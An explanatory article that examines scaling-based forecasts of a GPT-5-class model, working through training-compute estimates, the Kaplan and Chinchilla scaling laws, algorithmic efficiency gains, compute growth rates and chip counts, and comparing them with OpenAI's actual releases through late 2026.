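# Scaling-based arguments for the near-term arrival of GPT-5-class models

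## The argument in outline and what “GPT-5-class” means

OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, in March 2023. Over the next two years, many people argued that a much stronger successor would arrive soon. Their argument was based on scale. OpenAI had trained each numbered GPT model with roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before, and each had been plainly better than the last. The computing power for another such step was growing fast, so if the pattern held, GPT-5 would arrive within a few years.

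Many people expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much computation goes into AI models. The *‘GPT-5’ directory*, an index on the essayist Gwern's website, lists a 2024 report by Hays and Rafieyan whose sources expected a “materially better” GPT-5 by the middle of that year. Even sceptics of continued scaling tended to assume that GPT-5 would arrive. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a post on the forum LessWrong that was online by May 2024, assumed that GPT-5 would use about 250,000 chips, ten times as many as GPT-4. It expected the difficulty to come with GPT-6, which would need 2.5 million chips and 2.5 gigawatts of power. Its author later cut his confidence in the slowdown from 33% to 15%, after a commenter argued that companies could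 spread a training run over several sites. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* judged that data-centre campuses already under discussion could power training runs some 500 to 15,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030.

GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and disappointed many observers, as the AI publication Transformer reported in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 (*Introducing GPT‑5*, 2025), just under two years and five months after GPT-4. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a “generational leap”, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, came out on 17 November 2026, as Mynavi News reported in *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

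A model called GPT-5 did appear within a few years. But Epoch AI thinks it very likely that OpenAI trained it with less computation than GPT-4.5. If so, the forecast was right, but one of the main reasons for it was wrong. How much credit the argument deserves depends on what people meant by "GPT-5" and which of several separate claims they needed to reach their forecast.

### Training, loss and compute

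Developers build a model like GPT-4 in two stages. The first, usually the larger, is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text and code. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. After a great many of these adjustments, the developer has a base model.

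The loss measures how bad the predictions still are. Over T tokens of text that the model has not seen, it is

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

that is, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. At a probability of one half the loss would fall to 0.69. It cannot fall to zero on ordinary text, because most sentences could reasonably continue in more than one way, and researchers call the part that no model could remove the irreducible loss.

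Post-training is whatever the developer does to the base model afterwards. Developers teach the model to follow instructions, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to good results. Since about September 2024 they have also used reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Different post-training can turn one base model into several products. *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, counted GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 among OpenAI's recent base models and described most of the company's models as modifications of one another.

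Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the final training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, or arithmetic on decimal numbers). It equals the number of chips, times the operations each can do per second, times the fraction of that speed the run achieves, times the length of the run. For GPT-4, leaked data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Transformer, suggest about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the whole cluster at full speed would have done about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies the run achieved about a third of full speed, a normal rate for its size.

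Compute for the “final training run” excludes the experiments that preceded it. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably used more total compute than GPT-4.5 when those experiments are included, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller. When a large model generates training text for a small one, it is also unclear whether the large model's compute should count toward the small model's total. Until recently, most developers used about a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, so “training compute” and “pretraining compute” were nearly equal and writers used the terms interchangeably. Reasoning models have made it less safe to treat the two as the same.

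### The hundredfold rule

The table gives the whole-number GPT models, with GPT-4.5 added because so much turns on it.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the previous whole-number model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | – | – |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | about 10²¹ | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | about 3 × 10²³ | a few hundred |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | about 65 |
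| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | undisclosed; very likely more than GPT-5 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | undisclosed; very likely less than GPT-4.5 | at most about 25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | undisclosed; OpenAI's largest run up to then | unknown |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. OpenAI published GPT-3's size and the amount of text it was trained on, and the compute can be calculated from those. It published neither for GPT-4. The GPT-2 figure is accurate only to an order of magnitude and comes from Transformer's remark that 10²⁷ FLOP would repeat GPT-2's training a million times. The ceiling for GPT-5 is inferred from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, which in late 2025 described xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run to date. The size it gave works out to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times GPT-4.

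Epoch AI and Transformer both put the historical increase in compute between generations at about a hundredfold. That is reasonable as an average, since compute rose about 20,000-fold over the two steps from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or roughly 140-fold per step. But one step was a few hundredfold and the other about 65-fold, and there is no engineering reason for a generation to be any particular multiple.

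The looseness of the term makes only a modest difference to a forecast. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little under three years, a 65-fold increase about three months less, and a 300-fold increase about eight months more. Picking the wrong historical step would therefore have shifted a forecast by months. GPT-5's break from the pattern is a different kind of problem, because the model got the name with at most 25 times GPT-4's compute, well short of even the smaller step.

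Outside estimates of compute for recent models also need some care. Epoch AI grades its estimates by confidence, and its range for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold spread. It estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compute from the model's scores on benchmark tests, so that estimate can't be used as evidence that compute produces good scores.

### Three readings of “GPT-5-class”

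People who forecast a “GPT-5-class” model could have meant any of three things, and often did not say which.

One meaning of "GPT-5-class" is a model trained with about a hundred times GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is the easiest meaning to define but one of the hardest to check, because the leading companies have stopped publishing their compute figures. Progress toward this threshold was slower than the enthusiasm of 2023 suggested. The first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. For almost two years after GPT-4, no model in Epoch's data had passed five times GPT-4's compute. Grok 4 later reached about a quarter of the threshold. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer, which rounds the threshold to 10²⁷ FLOP, that he did not expect a pretraining run of that size before 2027. GPT-6 Astra may have come closer,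 but OpenAI's launch page gives no compute figure.

“GPT-5-class” can also mean a class of capability: a model that improves on GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3. Most people cared about this meaning, because they had no direct use for training compute. Applying it requires a scale for comparing the two improvements and a choice of starting point. GPT-5 looks like a larger improvement over the GPT-4 of March 2023 than over the best model on sale the week before its release. A given level of capability also doesn't require a fixed amount of compute. Mynavi News reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on a combined index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the September version of Astra. Sol, the smaller line of models, cost $1.01 per task and Astra $6.24. In about ten weeks, better methods had produced a level of capability that had earlier taken OpenAI's largest training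 run.

Finally, a GPT-5-class model can be defined by product name, as whatever OpenAI sells as GPT-5. Prediction markets and newspapers tend to use this definition because it is easy to verify, but OpenAI has complete control over the name. It released GPT-4.1 after GPT-4.5, and the LessWrong post *GPT-4.1 is a mini upgrade* complained about the reversed order. OpenAI also called GPT-5.6 Sol “a next-generation model” in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* and then announced GPT-6 Astra as “a new generation of intelligence”, so even the word “generation” does not reliably indicate a change in the whole number.

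Ted Sanders of OpenAI explained the company's current naming convention in remarks that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog on 28 October. Sanders wrote that a version number now indicates a model's order of release, its relationship to other releases and the size of the improvement. GPT-6.1, for example, came after GPT-5.6, may share training data or “personality” with other 6.1 models, and was not a big enough advance to justify the headlines and expectations that a 7 would bring. He does not include training compute among the things the number indicates. The other half of the name indicates model size, which he says explains much of the variation in performance. From smallest to largest, the sizes are Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra.

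The effect is visible in the prices Willison records. GPT-6 Astra launched at $10 per million input tokens, while GPT-6 Luna cost about $0.10, a tenth of the price of GPT-6.1 Terra. Price is a poor proxy for training compute, but a hundredfold spread between two GPT-6 models shows that the version number alone now indicates little about scale. Sanders was describing practice in late 2026, so his account does not prove what guided OpenAI in August 2025, but it does show that the company weighs public expectation when it picks a number.

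### The premises

Set out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. More training compute, sensibly spent, lowers a model's loss by a predictable amount.
2. The compute of the largest training runs grows at a known rate, so one can work out when a run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's will become possible.
3. A developer will build the larger model when it can, and will release it.
4. A lower loss brings greater capability, in about the proportion that earlier generations showed.

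These premises let us roughly calculate when a model as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-3 will be on sale.

The capability reading needs all four premises, which makes it the most exposed to error. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as independent should have given all four together only a 41% chance. The right figure is somewhat higher because the premises are not independent in practice. A developer's willingness to pay for a huge run (premise 3) depends largely on its belief that the run will lower the loss (premise 1) and that the lower loss will be useful (premise 4). The forecast can also succeed even if a premise fails, because a model can reach the capability class through better post-training, without a hundredfold larger training run.

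On the compute reading, the argument depends mainly on premise 2 and on the half of premise 3 that says someone will build the model. The model's quality doesn't directly matter, so a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP that produced a mediocre model would still count as GPT-5-class.

The product-name reading requires only a weak form of premise 3, that OpenAI will at some point release a model called GPT-5. OpenAI could have done this whenever it liked. It may have come close with a different model, since Epoch AI believes that GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. If OpenAI had been happier with the result, the forecast would have come true about five months earlier, with a model that used more compute than the eventual GPT-5.

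## How more compute lowers prediction error

The best-known early evidence for premise 1, that more compute predictably lowers the loss, came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind the GPT models, in sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The loss fell along a power law, which means that multiplying the compute by a given factor always removed the same proportion of the loss. For compute divided in the best way, they fitted

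L = (C₀/C)^0.050,

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. By this formula, ten times the compute leaves 89% of the loss and a hundred times leaves 79%. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve has to flatten before the loss reaches zero, but they saw no sign of flattening in their own runs.

They also asked how a developer should divide the compute. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about

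C ≈ 6ND

operations. For every token, each parameter costs two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out the adjustments. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues favoured size. On their fit, the best use of ten times the compute was a model about 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3 followed that advice, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, fewer than two tokens per parameter.

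### The Chinchilla law

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and concluded that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, a model should be 3.2 times as large and train on 3.2 times as much text. To test this, they used the same amount of compute as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, to train a model a quarter of the size on 1.4 trillion tokens. The smaller model, Chinchilla, beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks. Its ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

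Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula that much later work starts from:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss from the limited amount of text. A and B set how large these terms are, while the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

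A developer who only enlarges the model shrinks the first of the two terms and leaves the text term where it was. The best division is the one at which a little more compute would help equally in either place, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Combining this with C = 6ND gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)). Both terms then shrink together:

L − E ∝ C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β).

Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan's team had gone wrong by using one long training schedule for every run. Training procedures usually make smaller adjustments as a run goes on, so a schedule that was too long made short runs look worse than necessary. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing Kaplan's set-up and correcting one thing at a time. On one dataset of web text, they started with an exponent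 of about 0.84 for model size. Counting the computation in the model's last layer, which Kaplan's team had left out, lowered it to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, an opening phase of gentle adjustments that had taken up much of the smaller runs, lowered it to 0.60. Matching the schedule to the length of each run, as Hoffmann's explanation suggested, lowered it only to 0.57. When they instead tuned the other training settings for each model size and used no decay in the schedule, they got 0.50, the same as Chinchilla.

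In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) reached a compatible answer mostly by algebra. Kaplan's team did not count embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. Embeddings are a negligible part of a large model but a big part of a tiny one. When Pearce and Song left embeddings out of the Chinchilla formula and restricted it to Kaplan's small model sizes, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

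The two teams disagreed about how to divide the compute, but both found that the loss falls smoothly when a developer divides it well. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated that switching to the Chinchilla split cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. Developers also depart from the split on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising the training loss at a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model on far more text, because each answer then costs less to produce, even though the loss will be higher than the same compute could have achieved.

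### A hundredfold increase, worked through

The published exponents, to four decimal places, are α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, which give γ ≈ 0.155. Multiplying compute by 10 therefore leaves 10^(−0.155), or about 70%, of the reducible loss, and multiplying it by 100 leaves about 49%.

Those exponents turned out to be slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, then repeated the fit. The original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind probably had only 400 to 500. The published formula also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind had used 20 for Chinchilla. One cause was rounding, since writing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the text term by about 13% for a typical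 dataset. The other was a fitting program that stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, and they imply about 20 tokens per parameter.

The table applies both versions to an increase in compute from 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimate for GPT-4, to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The constants are specific to DeepMind's text and tokenizer, so the losses illustrate the effect of this increase but don't estimate GPT-4's actual loss.

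| | Published parameters | Corrected parameters |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Reducible loss left after 10 times the compute | 70% | 66% |
| Reducible loss left after 100 times the compute | 49% | 44% |
| Total loss at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.823 | 1.901 |
| Total loss at 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.757 | 1.854 |
| Fall in total loss | 0.066 (3.6%) | 0.047 (2.5%) |

The correction barely changes the share of reducible loss that remains, but it cuts the absolute gain by almost a third, because the corrected floor is higher and leaves less loss to remove. With or without the correction, the gain is far below the 21% fall in total loss that Kaplan's formula, which has no floor, gives for the same step. On the corrected numbers, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the right token rises from 14.9% to 15.7%. Premise 4 concerns whether so small a change in prediction amounts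 to a new generation of capability.

The floor is also hard to measure. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate E with a standard error of 0.03, which is large compared with the reducible loss of about 0.084 at GPT-4's scale in this example. A run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would also be far outside the data, using about 3,400 times the compute that DeepMind spent on Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curve in what should have been a straight line, so projections from very small models differed from projections from larger ones. *Skaling* (2026) compared a rival formula with Chinchilla's on several collections of training runs. On one full collection, the two formulas explained 99.8% and 99.5% of the variation in loss. When they were fitted to only an L-shaped selection of those runs, Chinchilla's error on the most distant predictions was about six times the rival's. A close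 fit within the range of the data is therefore weak evidence about a run thousands of times larger.

### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss

Better evidence comes from a forecast that OpenAI made while it was training GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company trained a set of small models with the same methods as GPT-4 and fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

to their losses, where c is the irreducible loss and b is negative. This has the same shape as the Chinchilla law once the developer has settled how to divide the compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a large body of the company's own code that it had kept out of the training data.

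The GPT-4 Technical Report is imprecise about how much compute the small models used. Its section on loss says they used “at most 10,000x less compute” than GPT-4, while its abstract says the models behind the report's predictions used no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the abstract's limit is about 2 × 10²² FLOP per model. OpenAI describes the match between predicted and actual loss as highly accurate and shows it in a plot, but gives no figure for the error.

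This forecast was the strongest support for premise 1 in 2023. OpenAI had extrapolated across at least a thousandfold increase in compute, and the next generation needed only a hundredfold increase. But the forecast was tested on only one run and one kind of text, and the company had more reason to publish a successful forecast than a failed one. The report also gives no figure for the forecast's error, which matters because the differences in loss are so small. In the corrected example above, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by 2.5%, so a 1% error would equal about two-fifths of a generation's improvement. The forecast also assumed that OpenAI's engineers could make the large run behave like the small ones, and the report describes a good deal of infrastructure work to make that happen.

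### Effective compute

A developer can also lower the loss without more compute, by using a better network design, a better training procedure or better-chosen text. Suppose a new method needs only C/f operations to match what the old method achieves with C. The efficiency gain is then f, and a run of C operations with the new method has an effective compute of f × C. In the formula, the gain simply multiplies the compute:

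L − E ∝ (fC)^(−γ).

Tripling efficiency lowers the loss as much as tripling compute. In their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues built efficiency gains into the separate terms of the Chinchilla law. They replaced model size N and amount of text D with effective versions of each, which grow exponentially over the years as methods improve. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

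"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" fits a scaling law to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved roughly every eight months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of a little under 3 each year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly factor between 5.3 and 1.8. The estimate covers only pretraining.

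Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got about 6 times a year, with a range from 1 to 50. They measured capability instead of loss, by combining scores on 38 benchmarks into one number per model. Their equation is

capability = k ln(compute) + b,

where k is the capability that extra compute buys when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. Among the leading models b rose by about 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168, so the yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The trouble lies in k. They could estimate it only from three families of Meta's Llama models. Llama 2 gives a gain of 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and because k sits in the exponent, a modest disagreement about it becomes an enormous one about the gain.

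The estimates of 3 and 6 times a year differ partly because the two papers measured different things. Benchmark scores reflect everything done to a finished model, including post-training, and the 2025 data extend into the period of reasoning models. The choice of models also matters. When Ho, Denain and colleagues followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9 times a year.

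Estimates of catch-up progress are higher still. They suggest that the compute a later developer needs to match a level some model has already reached falls by a factor of about 16 to 60 a year. Later developers have help that the first lacked, such as being able to train on a stronger model's outputs. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models trained this way from their own estimate because part of the compute behind them lies outside the final training run. A catch-up rate is appropriate for estimating when a small company could match GPT-4, but it is likely to be too high for predicting how good the next leading model will be.

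Effective compute depends heavily on which estimate of yearly progress in methods is used. Suppose a training run uses ten times GPT-4's compute and has two years of better methods. If those methods multiply effective compute by 3 each year, the run has 90 times GPT-4's effective compute, which is close to a full generation. If they multiply it by 6 each year, the run has 360 times as much. The lowest and highest estimates, 1 and 50 times a year, give 10 and 25,000 times GPT-4's effective compute.

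A single yearly rate may also be the wrong way to measure algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that the 2024 estimate implies. They removed modern improvements from small models one at a time and could explain less than a factor of 10. Improvements they took from other papers added less than another factor of 10. Most of the rest seems to come from changes whose benefit grows with scale. The largest was the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, that move and the switch to the Chinchilla split make up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a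 logarithmic scale.

If they are right, f grows with C rather than staying constant. A forecaster then can't multiply growth in compute by growth in efficiency as if the two were independent, because some of the growth in efficiency depends on growth in compute. Slower growth in compute would also slow growth in efficiency. However, their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2023 are extrapolated far beyond the models they tested. Their results show that small-scale experiments don't reproduce the headline gain, but are weaker evidence of how large the gain is at the scale of GPT-4.

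### No date, no list of abilities, and a need for text

The scaling formulas give the loss for a certain amount of compute, but not the year in which a developer will have that compute, so the argument relies on premise 2 for the date. The formulas also do not show which tasks a model will be able to do. Because the loss is an average, the same fall could come from slightly better guesses everywhere or from large improvements on a few difficult passages. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 report that certain capabilities "remain hard to predict", even though it had forecast the loss successfully.

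The Chinchilla law also assumes a supply of fresh text. Hoffmann and colleagues found similar results on web pages and on computer code, but limited that claim to training that goes through the text no more than once. Chinchilla's training exceeded that limit a little, going through Wikipedia 3.4 times and its main collection of web pages 1.24 times.

A training run with 100 times GPT-4's compute, or 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, would need far more text than the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one trillion parameters would need 26.5 trillion tokens and one with ten trillion would need 292 trillion. On those projections, this run would need a little under 100 trillion tokens. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 80 trillion, and the corrected formula gives about 70 trillion.

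Suppose a developer can find only 20 trillion different tokens and uses each once. The remaining compute can go into a larger model, with about 17 trillion parameters instead of just under 5 trillion. The reducible loss then falls from 0.084 to 0.041 by the corrected formula, compared with 0.037 if text were unlimited. The developer keeps about nine-tenths of the improvement, but the model needs about three and a half times as much compute to run. The next hundredfold increase in compute would lower the loss much less, because the text term alone stays at 0.028 however large the model becomes.

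That calculation is probably a little generous. It uses 1.2 tokens per parameter, and the formula is known to fail when a model has very little training text for its size. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs from their main fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because some had losses up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute.

The developer could instead go through the 20 trillion tokens about three and a half times. If the model learned as much from a repeated token as from a new one, this would recover the full improvement with the smaller and cheaper model. But repeated text eventually helps less, because a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it. Kaplan and colleagues measured this kind of penalty in 2020 and found that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text to avoid it. Developers still commonly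 make several passes, as Ho and colleagues noted in 2024, citing 2023 work by Muennighoff and colleagues. Ho and colleagues' estimate of efficiency gains hardly changed when they allowed for repetition.

Higher-quality text can partly substitute for more text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues (2024) in which better data lowered the optimal number of training tokens per parameter. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that data selection improves efficiency by up to a factor of 3, though they consider that figure highly uncertain. A shortage of text therefore seems more likely to make a single hundredfold increase in compute more expensive than to prevent it.

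## How compute growth is turned into a date

Premise 2 supplies the date that the scaling formulas leave out. If the compute of the largest training runs grows by a factor g each year, a k-fold increase takes

t = ln k / ln g

years. A hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years if compute grows fivefold a year and 3.3 years if it grows fourfold. Vladimir Nesov, a commentator who follows AI hardware closely, puts the growth at about twelve times every two years, or 3.5 times a year, which gives 3.7 years. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, a model with a hundred times its compute would then have come out in January, July or late November 2026.

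The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger step.

| Growth in compute | 65 times GPT-4 | 100 times GPT-4 | 200 times GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | October 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| 4 times a year | March 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 |
| 12 times every two years | July 2026 | November 2026 | June 2027 |

Roughly tripling the size of the step moves the date by eight to eleven months, about as much as switching from the fastest growth rate to the slowest. All nine dates fall after August 2025, when OpenAI released the model it called GPT-5.

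The people who expected GPT-5 in November 2023 can't have been relying on this formula. Compute would have had to grow a hundredfold in eight months, a rate of almost a thousandfold a year. Even a release in mid-2024 would have required growth of more than thirtyfold a year.

### Choosing the growth rate

The value of g depends on which models a forecaster counts. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that compute had grown 4.1 times a year since 2010 across all notable models. Among models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they were released, it grew 5.3 times a year over the whole period but only 4.2 times a year after 2018. Compute for language models grew 9.5 times a year from June 2017. A forecaster who used that figure would have expected a successor to GPT-4 with 100 times its compute by the end of March 2025.

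Extrapolating the fast growth would have been a mistake, because it was probably a one-off. Language models started small and caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds around mid-2020, after which the training compute of the biggest ones grew about fivefold a year. Epoch AI suggests a similar reason for the slowdown after 2018. Early experiments used far less hardware than was available, so developers could scale up quickly until, at around 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation. Its estimate of the recent growth rate also depends on which systems are counted, since leaving two Go-playing systems in the data lowers it from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year.

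Epoch AI summarized the growth in training compute as 4 to 5 times a year and checked that range against existing models. Starting from GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, fourfold annual growth would put the largest model at 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, and fivefold growth would put it at 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵. However, GPT-4 was among the models used to derive the range, which weakens the check. With only the data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have used a rate between 3 and 7 times a year. At those rates, a hundredfold increase takes between 2.4 and 4.2 years.

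These rates also describe the whole field, whereas a forecast of GPT-5 concerns one company. For OpenAI's top models, the central estimate is again fivefold growth in compute a year, but the 90% interval runs from threefold to tenfold. At those rates, OpenAI would reach a hundredfold increase between March 2025 and May 2027.

A forecaster can narrow the range by starting from a more recent model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 after training it with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which means the largest known run had grown almost exactly fourfold a year since GPT-4. At the three growth rates in the table, another fourfold increase, to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, would come between May and August 2026. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in July 2026, but this is poor evidence that nobody had done a larger one, because the leading companies had stopped publishing their figures.

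### Counting chips

The same date can be approached from the hardware. A run's compute is

C = chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds,

where utilisation is the share of the chips' full speed that the run achieves. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for large runs in 2024, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. A cluster of 100,000 running at 40% utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) performs about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 17 times GPT-4's compute. To reach 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time, a developer would need about 580,000 H100s. Training at 8-bit precision roughly doubles the speed of each chip and so halves the number.

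Nesov's figure of twelvefold growth every two years comes from a sequence of actual and planned training systems. The last two columns below use the same 100 days and 40% for each system.

| Year | Chips | Speed of the whole system (FLOP/s) | Compute in 100 days (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 10²⁰ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 17 |
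| 2026 | 400,000 GB200 or GB300 | 10²¹ | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 170 |

Oracle and the data-centre builder Crusoe are building the 2026 system for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. It could reach a hundred times GPT-4's compute in about two months, while the 2024 system would need more than a year and a half. Nesov concluded in early 2025 that a model with that much compute probably wouldn't appear that year, and that whatever OpenAI called GPT-5 would be something else. OpenAI did release a model called GPT-5 that year, and Epoch AI's later estimates support his view that it would use less than a hundred times GPT-4's compute.

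Nesov's growth rate is lower than Epoch AI's because it counts only the speed of the hardware. Training runs have also been getting longer, by about 1.4 times a year according to Epoch AI, which raises Nesov's 3.5 times a year to 4.9. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a slower rate for hardware, with the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5 times a year. Combined with longer runs, that comes to 3.5 times a year.

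The dates can be checked against Epoch AI's estimates of data centre capacity, which are based on satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI expresses capacity as the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, was the first in its data to pass 580,000, in March 2026. A 100-day run that started then would have ended in early July. Abilene had the equivalent of about 510,000 H100s in May, and Epoch AI expected it to reach a million in November, which only just matches Nesov's projection for the year.

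These estimates are rough. Epoch AI expects its figures for the record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 on capacity and three months on the date about 80% of the time. A company might also use one site for several jobs, or link several sites for one run. Still, the chip count points to the same year as the growth formula.

### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so that he could add gains that multiply one another. He estimated that training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year and that more efficient methods were adding another half. From GPT-4 to the end of 2027, he expected two to three orders of magnitude from compute and one to three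 from more efficient methods, for a total of three to six, with a best guess of about five.

He also counted gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. His examples included training on human feedback, letting a model reason step by step, and giving it tools and a longer memory for the task at hand. He thought the combined gains could plausibly produce another jump by 2027 as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

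To add the numbers up, Aschenbrenner has to assume that a tenfold gain in efficiency has the same effect as ten times the compute, that both trends will last until 2027, and that his other two numbers don't already include the gains from unhobbling. He also assumes that another order of magnitude will add as much capability as it did before (premise 4).

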